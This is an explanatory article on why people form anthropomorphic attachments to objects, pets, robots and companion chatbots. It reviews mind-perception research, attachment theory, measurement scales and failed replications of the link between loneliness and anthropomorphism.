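# Why people form anthropomorphic attachments to objects, animals and machines

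## What is an anthropomorphic attachment, and how do psychologists measure one?

An anthropomorphic attachment is a lasting emotional bond with an animal or thing that someone treats, in some respects, as a person. Psychologists have studied such bonds with blankets, soft toys, pets, cars, robots, fictional characters and, more recently, chatbots. People differ considerably in how strongly they feel these bonds and in what they believe about the animal or thing.

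One man interviewed for Brédart's *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Giving Personal Names to Objects* (2021) called his car Josephine because its licence plate began with JSP. A dog owner asks a spaniel whether it has been good today, in the voice people use with toddlers. In *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), by Sung, Guo and colleagues, the owner of a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, had to send "Spot" back to the manufacturer and accept a different unit, and reported "some real reservation" about the exchange. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, China, was still so distracted a month after losing her chatbot partner, Ai Rui, that she cut her hand while chopping food and did not notice. Her story comes from 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), a report on users whose companions disappeared in July 2026, when new Chinese rules on humanlike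 AI services took effect.

### Seeing a mind and forming a bond

Anthropomorphism means attributing humanlike traits, intentions, feelings or awareness to something that is not human. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) give the examples of "wrathful gods, fickle computers, and selfish genes" in *Social Cognition Unbound*. *On Seeing Human* (2007), by the same three psychologists, proposed the theory that most later work tests. It traces anthropomorphism to what people know about humans, their wish to understand and predict their surroundings, and their wish for company.

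Anthropomorphism happens in the observer, but robot researchers often use the word for a machine's humanlike appearance as well. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) argue for keeping the two separate. A designer can give a robot eyes and a face, and people may still not attribute human qualities to it. Users may also credit a plain machine with moods, which Phillips and de Visser call emergent anthropomorphism. The Roomba, a low, round machine that beeps, is one example. Their own example is a robot that backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened and another that it is politely making room, so both have attributed something human to the same movement.

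The term needs some care with animals. A dog really does feel hunger and fear, so describing it as hungry or afraid is hardly anthropomorphism. Its owner goes further if she believes that it understands her question or feels ashamed of damaging the sofa. Psychologists who study anthropomorphism mostly leave aside whether she is right and ask why she believes it.

A person has an anthropomorphic attachment to a thing when they feel a bond with it and also treat it in some way as someone. Either can occur without the other. A common questionnaire on anthropomorphism includes the statement "On occasion I feel that my computer/printer is being deliberately awkward", and a person can agree strongly with it yet throw the printer out without regret. The owner of a wedding ring may love it for forty years and grieve if it is lost, without supposing that it has thoughts or feelings. The ring matters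 because of the person and the day it recalls.

Naming an object is not a reliable sign of an anthropomorphic attachment to it. Brédart found that 47 of his 130 participants had named at least one object as adults, most often a car. Yet 19 of those 47 said that they attributed no feelings or thoughts to the object. Some had named it for fun, some because their friends did, and some to tell two storage cabinets apart. The namers did tend to anthropomorphize more in general, averaging 19 points out of 60 on the questionnaire with the awkward printer, against 10 for the other participants. Brédart recruited his own acquaintances and people they knew, so his sample can't reliably show how common naming is in the wider population, but it does show that people can name an object without attributing a mind to it.

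People who see a mind in something they are attached to seem to feel more strongly about it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities devoted to AI companions, found that strong anthropomorphism and intense grief occurred together when a companion came to an end. A study of this kind cannot show which came first. People may grieve because they saw the companion as a person, or they may come to see anything they already love that way.

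### The two dimensions of a perceived mind

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, found that people judge minds on two scales, whereas most psychologists had assumed a single scale with a stone at the bottom and an adult human at the top. They asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a five-month-old baby, an adult woman, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. In each survey, respondents answered one question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction.

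The researchers then averaged the ratings and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping measures that rise and fall together. They found two groups, which they named experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. Agency is the capacity to act and plan, and includes self-control, morality, memory and thought.

Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. Dogs show the opposite pattern, since people readily grant them fear and hunger but not much planning. When machines score at all, they tend to score on agency. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which compared a range of AI systems, people gave the highest rating for mental agency to Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. They rated a robot dog named Jennie far below an ant on experience.

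The two dimensions are linked to different moral responses. Gray and colleagues found that people's judgments of which character more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Their judgments of which character it would be more painful to harm correlated more with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). So the man swearing at his printer treats it as an agent that has wronged him, while the owner who feels sorry for a vacuum cleaner stuck under a chair treats it as something that can suffer. Liking a character correlated with both dimensions.

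The two dimensions are less separate than the usual summary suggests. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%, which is fairly close to the old single scale. Hunger belongs almost entirely to experience and self-control almost entirely to agency, but Gray and colleagues' supplement shows that consciousness, personality and pride belong to both nearly equally. Thirteen characters are also few for an analysis of 18 capacities, and the respondents were volunteers, mostly white and mostly Christian. Comparing pairs has a further limit that matters for objects, because it can show that people rank Charlie above Kismet for pain but not whether they think Kismet feels any.

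Even so, the distinction appears in Brédart's study, which was not designed to test it. Of the 28 people who saw something psychological in an object they had named, 21 ticked feelings and 4 ticked thoughts. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who see a mind in a cherished possession more often believe it can be hurt than that it can plan.

### What makes a bond an attachment

Psychologists use the word "attachment" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, where a person can be attached to a coffee mug. Their usage comes from the theory that the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain why infants cling to their caregivers. The developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth provided much of the evidence for it by watching how one-year-olds behaved in an unfamiliar room when their mothers left and came back. Later researchers extended the theory to adults. It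 holds that stress or discomfort activates an innate system that moves people to seek out an attachment figure, someone they regard as reliable or protective.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes four markers that researchers use to recognise such a bond, and Cheng Yu's case shows how they apply beyond infancy. The first is proximity maintenance, the effort to stay close. Cheng Yu worked until nearly one in the morning, then opened the same chat window to tell Ai Rui that she had finished. The second is separation distress, the sadness and longing that follow an absence or loss. After she lost Ai Rui, she fell asleep rereading their old conversations. The third is the safe haven, which means turning to the figure for comfort when something goes wrong. Cheng Yu would have sent Ai Rui a photograph of the cut if he had still been there.

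The fourth marker, the secure base, is harder to find in her story. A toddler explores a room because a parent is sitting in it, and an adult with a dependable partner may take a risky job for much the same reason. Nothing in the report indicates that Ai Rui gave Cheng Yu this kind of confidence in the rest of her life. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots, systems built for an ongoing personal relationship, show all four markers, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative.

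Few bonds with things would pass the whole test. A driver may miss an old car for months after selling it, yet never have sat in it for comfort after a bad day. It seems better to treat the four markers as separate questions about a bond than to require a bond to meet all four.

Attachment theory also describes a caregiving system, which moves a person to protect and comfort whatever seems needy or distressed. A child seeks safety, and the caregiving system moves the parent to supply it. Pet owners can take both roles, since the dog that consoles them also needs feeding and is afraid of fireworks. In a table comparing the targets of attachment, De Freitas lists pets, humans and AI companions as able to elicit care but leaves the entry for objects blank. That looks too strict, since Sung and colleagues interviewed Roomba owners who "worried" about a robot in trouble and went to "rescue" it.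 However, De Freitas presents the table as a comparison of ideal types, not a set of measurements, and a machine that moves about and gets stuck is not a typical object.

Parasocial relationships are a different kind of bond, formed one-sidedly with media figures or fictional characters. An example is a viewer's affection for a newsreader who has never heard of her. The viewer need not be mistaken about anything, because the newsreader really has a mind, but the newsreader does not reply to her. A fictional character has no mind and does not reply either. A chatbot does reply, so the parasocial label fits it only loosely.

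### Questionnaires and their limits

The standard measure of a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley introduced in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). It has 30 questions, 15 of which count towards the score: five about animals and ten about machines and nature. A typical question is "To what extent does a car have free will?" Waytz and colleagues found that scores predict how much moral concern people extend to a nonhuman agent, how much they trust it, and how much it influences them.

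Expert reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of scales for research on robots, gave the IDAQ 69% of the points on their checklist, faulting it partly for testing its first set of items on too few people. David et al. (2025), in *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, make the more basic complaint that its questions are strange. They point out that many people will find it unreasonable to be asked whether the ocean has consciousness, and will answer "not at all" whatever they feel about the ocean. They wrote plainer statements, such as "I feel that this object can get lonely", and showed 500 adults a picture of a crocheted toy cactus. Most still chose the lowest answer to every statement. About half denied that the cactus could be happy or sad, and nine in ten denied that it could do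 things on purpose. Odd wording therefore cannot fully explain why adults score low, since most do not endorse the idea that an object has feelings or intentions even when asked directly.

The IDAQ also measures a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize, not how she sees a particular thing, such as her own car. To measure that, researchers ask her to rate the thing itself. Phillips and de Visser warn that one of the scales used for this, the Godspeed questionnaire for robots, mixes items about humanlike appearance with items about the qualities people attribute to a robot. They want researchers to stop confusing the two.

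Psychologists usually measure loneliness, the felt gap between the relationships people have and those they want, with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its 20 questions include "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", with answers from "never" to "always". Loneliness differs from being alone, so someone who lives alone contentedly can score lower than an unhappy member of a large family.

Some attachment scales measure a person's style in relationships generally, and others measure the strength of one bond. The Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire is the first kind. Agreeing with its statement "I worry about being abandoned" counts towards attachment anxiety, a lasting tendency to crave closeness and fear abandonment. The Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale is the second kind. It includes the statement "My pet understands me", and agreeing with that is itself anthropomorphism.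 Scores on this scale will therefore show some correlation with scores on the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) simply because both contain questions about animal minds.

All these instruments rely on self-report, and their main weakness is that people can talk about a thing as if it were a person without believing that it is one. One owner of several cleaning robots told Sung and colleagues that one was "more crazy" and another "more refined", but knew that they ran much the same software. A rating from 0 to 10 doesn't show whether someone holds such a belief or only talks that way. People also have reasons to hide an attachment. Cheng Yu told nobody about Ai Rui. Other users campaigned against the deletions, which were made under rules that forbid services to induce emotional dependence. They insisted to 凤凰网 that they had no such dependence and were only defending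 their digital intellectual property.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying what people write unprompted. Sung and colleagues read 760 messages on a Roomba forum and found signs of intimacy with the robot in 188 of them. But people who join such a forum are already enthusiasts, so researchers cannot infer from this count how many ordinary owners feel the same.

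## Why do people see minds in things and animals?

The tendency to see minds in things varies with age, culture and situation, and even within one person from one day to the next. A driver who usually gives no thought to her car's feelings may pat the dashboard and plead with it when it won't start. The psychologist Nicholas Epley uses this example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* to disagree with the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1757 of a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". Epley accepts that the tendency exists but thinks Hume made it sound far too uniform. *On seeing human*, by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, tries to explain when people anthropomorphize and when they do not.

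### A first guess and its correction

The theory treats anthropomorphism as reasoning from the familiar to the unfamiliar. When a robot backs away from a person who has never met one before, she knows far more about people, especially herself, than about robots, so that knowledge comes to mind first. She backs away from things that frighten her, so the robot looks frightened to her. She may then correct this guess using other knowledge, such as that some robots have sensors that stop them bumping into people. If she doesn't know anything like that, or lacks the time or energy to think about it, she keeps her first guess. The knowledge that comes to mind first is called elicited agent knowledge, and it is the first of the theory's three factors.

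Guessing at another person's thoughts by starting from oneself is sensible and often accurate, as Waytz (2013) points out in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. People do the same with things that are much less like them. Waytz gives the example of young children in industrialized, urban societies, who credit animals with human capacities before they have learned enough biology to correct the guess.

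Adults have the knowledge but do not always use it. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* discusses experiments on adults under cognitive load, meaning that they had to do a second mental task at the same time. They became more likely to explain natural events by a purpose, agreeing, for example, that the sun radiates in order to nurture life. Presumably they still knew their school physics, but the second task kept them from applying it. This supports the correction step only indirectly, because someone can think that the sun exists for our benefit without thinking that it has a mind.

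The other two factors are what the theory calls effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, and sociality motivation, the wish for company. They affect how readily a person applies her knowledge of humans to other things and how hard she tries to correct the result. A car that won't start frustrates the first wish, and an empty house may frustrate the second.

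Some predictions follow from this about when people will not anthropomorphize. A mechanic should plead with a stalled engine less than her customer does, because she thinks of a blocked fuel line as readily as he thinks the engine is in a bad mood. People should see little sign of a mind in a lift that arrives whenever they press the button. And people with plenty of company should have less reason to look for it in their belongings. Waytz sees a parallel in how people treat each other. In experiments, participants put in powerful roles were more willing to treat others as means to an end, perhaps because powerful people have less need to work out what others are thinking.

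Effectance motivation could also reduce anthropomorphism. A driver who badly wants to know why her car stalls might open the bonnet or look up the fault code, and find a better explanation than that the car is spiteful. The wish to understand should lead people to see a mind only when they have no other explanation. This is common with modern gadgets, because most owners could not describe how they work, but it means that the motive's effect depends on what people know.

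### Moving shapes, faces and voices

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle and in and out of it. When asked what happened, all but one of the viewers told a story about characters with intentions and feelings. Heider later explained that anyone who sees only movements in the film sees "a chaos of juxtaposed items", and that the events become connected once the viewer gives the figures motives.

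The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film have no faces, limbs or voices, so movement alone can bring knowledge of humans to mind. A triangle that changes direction without being pushed, or follows a circle into a corner, moves like a person or animal rather than a stone. However, the film is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Asking people to describe a film invites a story, and a viewer who says the triangle is angry need not believe it. Heider and Simmel also arranged the movements, so a viewer who reports a chase has noticed something they put there.

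Phillips and de Visser count behaviour as well as looks as part of a humanlike design. By that standard, the triangles are humanlike only in their movement. Viewers infer the mind they see in the triangles, and here the design encouraged that inference. Phillips and de Visser call this match between design and inference "aligned anthropomorphism".

Faces and bodies seem to bring different parts of this knowledge to mind. Phillips and de Visser cite research in which people judged robots from their appearance. Facial features led people to credit a robot with feelings, an understanding of other minds and a sense of right and wrong. The body, especially arms, legs and hands, mattered more when people judged whether a robot could deal with the physical world. If that is right, designers can encourage people to see some of these capacities in a robot without the others. Phillips and de Visser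 suggest that a hospital might want its linen-delivery robots to lack the facial cues that make robots look like moral decision-makers, so that people don't leave moral decisions to them.

Giving a machine a voice can also encourage people to see a mind in it. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator. Some drove themselves, some rode in a self-driving car that didn't speak, and some rode in one that introduced itself as Iris in a soothing female voice. Those who rode with Iris rated the car as more intelligent and trustworthy than the others did. When the experimenters staged an accident, these riders also startled less, and they blamed the car and its makers less than people who had driven themselves. Epley concludes that a name, a gender and a voice are enough to make people see a mind in a machine. But Iris also told riders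 what was happening, for example that a car had turned into their lane and that it was going to slow down in response. Knowing why the car is braking is a good reason to be calm, whether or not a rider thinks the car has a mind. From Chicago Booth's description, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the voice and how much from the information.

Humanlike features don't always lead people to see a mind in a robot. Phillips and de Visser use the term humanlike design misalignment for robots whose eyes or gestures leave people unmoved, which may happen when the cues are incomplete or clash. Someone who builds robots may also conclude that a robot doesn't see with its eyes and that a colleague added them to put customers at ease. Phillips and de Visser expect people generally to attribute fewer human qualities to robots as they learn how robots work, though some will continue to attribute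 many.

They have a fourth category, appropriate non-human interpretation, for machines that people correctly take to be nonhuman. Their example is Aibo, Sony's robot dog, which people tend to treat as a pet that needs training. The example is awkward because an owner who thinks Aibo is pleased to see her has still attributed a feeling to a machine, even though she hasn't mistaken it for a person. It may matter little for attachment whether the feeling is a person's or a dog's.

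### Unpredictable gadgets

A car seems to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward as the driver brakes, but not when it responds to every touch of the pedals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how imagining a mind might help people make sense of the unpredictable car. They can predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. This works well with chess computers, because "it wants to protect its queen" is far easier to use than a description of the program.

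Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson tested part of this idea with marbles moved by an electromagnet, in an experiment that Waytz summarizes. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely said that the marbles were trying to do anything. Those who did not control it, and so needed an explanation for the movement, used the language of intention significantly more often.

The main evidence on effectance comes from *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010). The researchers first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much they thought of them as having minds. People whose computers malfunctioned more often tended to see more of a mind in them. This fits the theory but proves little, since people who already think of a computer as wilful may count and remember its failures more carefully.

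In three further studies, the researchers had participants evaluate gadgets and robots that operated either predictably or unpredictably. In one version, participants read descriptions of gadgets that differed in how reliably they worked. Participants in all three studies saw more of a mind in the unpredictable machines. Because the researchers decided which machines were unpredictable, the owner's memory can't explain the result.

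An erratic gadget may instead seem more human because people are also hard to predict. Unpredictability would then work like a face or a voice, by bringing to mind what people know about humans, and the wish for control would play no part. Another experiment by Waytz and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. Everyone watched videos of a robot, and the researchers randomly chose which participants would earn money for predicting what it did. Those who could earn money anthropomorphized the robot more. The payment gave them a stronger reason to work out the robot's behavior without making the robot more erratic or humanlike. This is the best single piece of evidence for effectance as a motive, although the money may also have made people watch more closely.

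In one experiment, participants who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than those who expected a predictable one. In another, Epley, Waytz and others showed people a video of two dogs, and viewers attributed more humanlike traits to the dog that moved less predictably. Viewers with a strong general desire for control attributed more of these traits to both dogs.

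Some of the evidence Waytz drew on in 2013 has since weakened. In experiments from 2008, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky made people feel that they lacked control, and found that they then saw more objects in images of fuzzy dots. Waytz took this as a sign that people without control look for patterns of any kind, including minds. The psychologists Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder later ran a series of experiments with similar methods and found no such effect. The gadget studies do not depend on this effect, because they varied a particular machine's behaviour or the reward for predicting it, not people's general sense of control. But the later results are a reason for caution about the broader claim that anyone who feels powerless will start to see minds everywhere.

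Waytz and colleagues also scanned participants' brains. Regions that are active when people think about other people's mental states were more active when participants considered unpredictable gadgets. Epley takes this as a hint that describing a computer as having a mind of its own "may not be mere metaphor". But activity in these regions cannot show that participants believed the gadgets had minds. A reader working out why Anna Karenina leaves her husband also thinks about mental states, but knows that Anna does not exist.

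Not all brain studies agree. Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020), in *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, note that research on anthropomorphism often finds activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, instead of in several of the areas that respond when people think about other people. They suggest that this difference may allow someone to give an object a mental life while still knowing that it is an object. They also acknowledge that the difference may arise because the triangles shown in some studies are much simpler to look at than people.

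Effectance combines the wish to explain with the wish to predict, but experiments by Harris and colleagues suggest that explaining and predicting are separate activities. They made new films in the manner of Heider and Simmel, in which one figure helped or hindered another with a task such as climbing a slope. People described the figures in more human terms when explaining harmful behaviour than when explaining helpful behaviour, and the pattern reversed when they predicted what would happen next. The brain-scanning part of the research had only 16 usable participants, so the suggestion rests on the behavioural result. Someone who swears at a jammed printer is mostly trying to explain why it jammed, and malice is one explanation.

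### The rock and the bear

The three-factor theory describes when people see minds, but not why humans are so quick to do it. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie offered an evolutionary explanation in his book *Faces in the Clouds* (1993). Mistaking a bear for a rock can kill a walker, while the opposite mistake only wastes a little energy on running away. Natural selection should therefore favour walkers who, when unsure, assume they are seeing a bear.

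Suppose a walker sees a dark shape that could be a bear or a rock, and let *p* be the chance that it is a bear. Running makes sense when *p* times the harm of ignoring a bear exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of running from a rock. If ignoring a bear is a thousand times as harmful, the walker should run whenever *p* is above about one in a thousand. Someone who runs from shapes with a 1% chance of being bears will be wrong 99 times out of 100, but running is still the better policy. Ann McGill, a marketing scholar, makes a similar point in Chicago Booth about faces: an ancestor who failed to notice one approaching might have been eaten by a predator.

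Barrett, who ran the marble experiment, built on this reasoning to propose that people have a hypersensitive agency detection device. This mental mechanism leads them to perceive an agent on very slight evidence, such as a rustle in the bushes. In his view, it also helps explain why belief in ghosts and gods is so common.

There is little direct evidence for such a device. The argument that false alarms are less harmful than missed agents shows that a bias towards seeing agents would have been useful, but not that it evolved, let alone as a separate mechanism. General caution or learning would produce the same behaviour. A child who has heard about bears expects them when walking through a wood at dusk, and may think they see one without any special detector. If the device exists, frightened people should detect agents that are not there more often than calm people do. David Maij, Hein van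 Schie and van Elk tested this prediction in the laboratory and found little support for it.

Defenders can answer that no laboratory frightens people as a dark wood does, because participants know they are safe. They can also point to an experiment by Carey Morewedge in which people played games for money against an unknown partner. After a loss or an unfair split, players were more inclined to think the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. This result fits the rock-and-bear argument, but players could also have drawn that conclusion because they had noticed that other people are a common source of unfairness.

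It seems safer to claim only that people are quick to suspect an agent, whatever the cause. Even this claim explains little about attachment. Detecting an agent means deciding whether anyone is there, while anthropomorphism usually begins with a thing the person has already identified. The walker's mistake lasts until he takes a second look, but the owner of a car called Josephine has looked at it every day for years and never doubted that it was a car. The evolutionary account is better at explaining why someone jumps at a coat on a door than why she talks to her Roomba.

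### An alarm clock that runs away

Clocky is an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away when it goes off, so its owner has to get up to silence it. Psychologists have used it in several experiments, and it is a useful example of how the three factors combine.

The wheels are there to get someone out of bed. In Phillips and de Visser's terms, they count as a humanlike feature only if the designer meant them to mimic a person's behaviour. The name more clearly encourages people to treat the clock as a character. But neither gives the clock a mind, and when its owner gropes under the bed and mutters that it is hiding from her, she is imagining the intention.

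She does so partly because of how the clock moves. Nothing pushes it, and it heads away from the person trying to catch it, as a child does at bath time. This makes her think of how people behave, as the triangles did for Heider and Simmel's viewers. She also knows that the clock contains a motor and a timer, and at noon she would probably say so. Experiments on distracted adults suggest that at half past six she may find it harder to correct her first impression.

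Effectance, the need to predict and control one's surroundings, gives her a further reason to see a mind in the clock. She needs to switch it off and cannot tell which way it will go. The theory implies that the clock would soon lose its personality if it always rolled to the same corner. The same would happen on a Sunday, even if the clock stayed unpredictable, because she would have no need to catch it.

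Calling the clock sneaky may make the owner feel that she understands it better. In the last of their studies, Waytz and colleagues showed people short films of a mobile alarm clock, a puppy, a humanoid robot and a set of moving shapes. Participants wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. They then reported that they understood the humanized ones better and could predict them better. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reasonably infers that the influence may run in both directions: uncertainty leads people to see a mind, and seeing a mind makes them feel less uncertain. Waytz asks whether anthropomorphizing a chess computer makes anyone more likely to beat it, and leaves the question open.

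If she is also lonely, the theory predicts that she will be more likely to see a mind in the clock, because she lacks company. Epley, Waytz and others found that lonelier people attributed more humanlike traits to gadgets such as Clocky, and *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports the same association in a larger sample of 178 people.

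## Does loneliness make people see minds in things?

Of the theory's three factors, the wish for company has produced the least consistent results. Under the compensation hypothesis, people who lack human contact make up for it by humanizing whatever is at hand. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, tested this in three studies of gadgets, gods and pets. In a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Solitude conjures imaginary companions* (2010), they argue that loneliness changes how people conceive of a dog, not only how much they enjoy having it around. On their account, a lonely person may end up with "a mindful gadget, a thoughtful pet, or a god" for company.

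### Gadgets, gods and pets

The gadget study had only 20 volunteers, who answered three questions about their loneliness in an online survey and rated four gadgets they had only read about. The lonelier volunteers rated the gadgets as more humanlike. With 20 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a study this small will usually miss a modest link and will probably exaggerate any link it finds. As the psychology blog Effortless Incitement (2009) points out, the result also doesn't show whether loneliness caused the higher ratings. People who find their gadgets good company may make less effort to see their friends.

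The researchers next tried to make people feel lonely. Participants at the University of Chicago completed a 90-question personality test and learned their real extraversion scores, which made the prediction that followed more believable. Half then received a prediction, supposedly from a computer, that they would be lonely later in life, and the other half that they would always have close relationships. Those told to expect loneliness reported stronger belief in ghosts, angels, the devil, miracles, curses and God, but only if they already believed in God. Epley told Live Science, in *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural*, that feeling lonely "made them more religious essentially", but he did not expect sudden conversions.

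This is quite different from seeing a mind in an alarm clock. A curse isn't an agent, and a believer may turn to God after bad news for comfort or out of habit, without thinking of God as any more humanlike. The forecast was also unpleasant, so any bad news might have had the same effect.

The third study dealt with the last of these problems by including a group who felt bad for a different reason. Fifty-seven students watched a film clip and tried to empathize with the main character. One group saw *Cast Away*, in which a man is stranded alone on an island, another saw the thriller *The Silence of the Lambs*, and a third saw the baseball comedy *Major League*. Everyone then rated their belief in the supernatural and picked the three traits, from a list of 14, that best described a pet they knew. Some traits were social and humanlike, such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic", and others, such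 as "energetic" and "fearful", described simple behaviour. Finally, they said what they saw in 20 ambiguous drawings, some of which suggested faces.

Viewers of *Cast Away* chose more humanlike traits for their pets and reported stronger supernatural belief than the other two groups. Viewers of *The Silence of the Lambs* saw the most faces. Fear and loneliness therefore seemed to have different effects, which is what the researchers wanted to show.

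*Cast Away* was an unfortunate choice, because its most famous scenes show the castaway befriending a volleyball. Students who knew the film may have had an example of anthropomorphism in mind when they described the pet, whether or not they felt lonely.

A more serious problem is that the result did not replicate. Sandstrom and Dunn repeated the film study for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, in which the Open Science Collaboration reran 100 published studies. According to the project's data, available on R-universe, the original effect size (eta squared) was 0.12, which psychologists would call medium to large. In the replication, with 78 participants, it was 0.02 and far from significant (*p* = 0.68). The procedure was almost the same, except that participants wore headphones and saw four drawings on a page instead of one. Sandstrom and Dunn had estimated a 95%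 chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and they recorded their result as "extremely surprising".

The figure of 0.12 measures how much the whole pattern of responses, across supernatural beliefs, pets and faces, differed between the three clips. It includes the faces seen by frightened viewers as well as the traits that lonely viewers chose for their pets, so it doesn't directly measure how much loneliness leads people to humanize pets. Both studies could have missed a smaller effect on pets alone.

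ISPR's *Study: Loneliness affects judgments about whether faces are real or artificial* (2014), a notice from the International Society for Presence Research, describes an experiment that offers some support using a different kind of task. Participants looked at pictures that blended dolls' faces with human ones and judged which faces were alive. Lonelier people judged more of them to be alive. So did people whom the researchers had told to expect an isolated future, compared with people told to expect lasting friendships. This task avoids strange questions about whether a clock has feelings. But no group was told nothing about its future, so the promise of friendship may have made people stricter, rather than the threat of isolation making them more lenient. The pictures were also partly human, so the results may not apply to objects like alarm clocks.

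### Thinking of someone close

If loneliness makes people humanize gadgets, reminding them of a good relationship should make them do it less. Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci of McGill University tested this prediction in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*. The 178 participants first answered questionnaires on loneliness, self-esteem, the need to belong and attachment style. Some then thought about someone important to them whom they trusted, listed six of that person's traits, imagined being together, and wrote a few sentences about how it felt. The others did the same for an acquaintance.

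Everyone then read about four gadgets, including Clocky, and rated them on social and other qualities. Vice's *Lonely people are more likely to see objects as humanlike* gives "having a mind of its own" as an example of the social qualities and efficiency as an example of the others. Bartz and her colleagues again found the link with loneliness. They also found that people who had thought about someone close anthropomorphized the gadgets less than those who had thought about an acquaintance.

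This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose which participants thought about a close relationship and which thought about an acquaintance. However, everyone thought about another person before rating the gadgets. Thinking about an acquaintance for ten minutes may remind a lonely person that she has few close friends, so the difference between the groups could come from the acquaintance task raising ratings rather than the close relationship task lowering them.

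They also found that attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Attachment avoidance, a preference for keeping other people at a distance, did not predict it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, Bartz argues that this pattern suggests an intense search for sources of support.

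The difference between the two kinds of insecurity also means that frankness can't easily explain the whole result. People who readily admit to being lonely may also readily admit to odd thoughts about their alarm clocks, and that alone would produce a correlation between the two questionnaires. But such people should also score higher on avoidance, which had no link with the gadget ratings.

It also changes what the result means for the idea of compensation. A person high in attachment anxiety may have a husband, close family and a busy social life. Like a lonely person, she wants more closeness than she feels she has, or can count on keeping. On this reading, how much someone wants company matters more than how much she has.

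### The registered replication

Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the original gadget study with 885 US participants recruited through the online work platform MTurk. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. This prevents researchers from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards and journals from rejecting a paper because its result is uninteresting.

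The participants completed a longer loneliness scale that included the three questions the original volunteers had answered. They rated the original gadgets and also answered questions about a pet and about supernatural beings, so that the researchers could check whether chronic loneliness was linked to each of the three kinds of anthropomorphism. Xiao and colleagues found "weak-to-no empirical support" for a link. A sample of 885 has roughly an 85% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1, so any effect of chronic loneliness on these answers is probably small. Chambers (2024), the editor who recommended the paper, calls the result a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*.

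In a reply to their reviewer, published by Peer Community in Registered Reports as *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, the researchers acknowledge two problems with the measures. Many participants gave the lowest possible answers, as most adults did when David and colleagues asked them about a crocheted cactus. If almost everyone says that a gadget has no feelings, there is little variation for loneliness to explain. The ratings of gadgets, pets and supernatural beings also correlated only weakly with each other, although the original research had treated them all as signs of the same tendency.

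The original paper did not report average scores for the gadgets, so we can't tell whether people rated them higher in 2008. The gadgets have also aged. Clocky, a clock on wheels, may have seemed livelier before people could talk to their phones. The reviewer, John Protzko, called this objection a "trap" for replicators, since critics can complain about old materials if researchers keep them and about changed materials if they don't. His concern is fair, but only a study with both old and new gadgets could show whether Clocky seems less lively now.

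Participants anthropomorphized gadgets less when they saw them as controllable, which suggests that the low scores do not explain everything. The ratings varied enough to reveal a link with one of the theory's motives, though not with the other. This fits the earlier experiments on unpredictable machines, but part of the link may come from the wording, because saying that a gadget has a mind of its own is very close to saying that one can't control it. Protzko had raised a similar worry about another part of the study, as Chambers (2022) records in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*. Xiao and colleagues wanted to compare anthropomorphism with belief in free will, but their measure of anthropomorphism included a question about whether the thing has free will.

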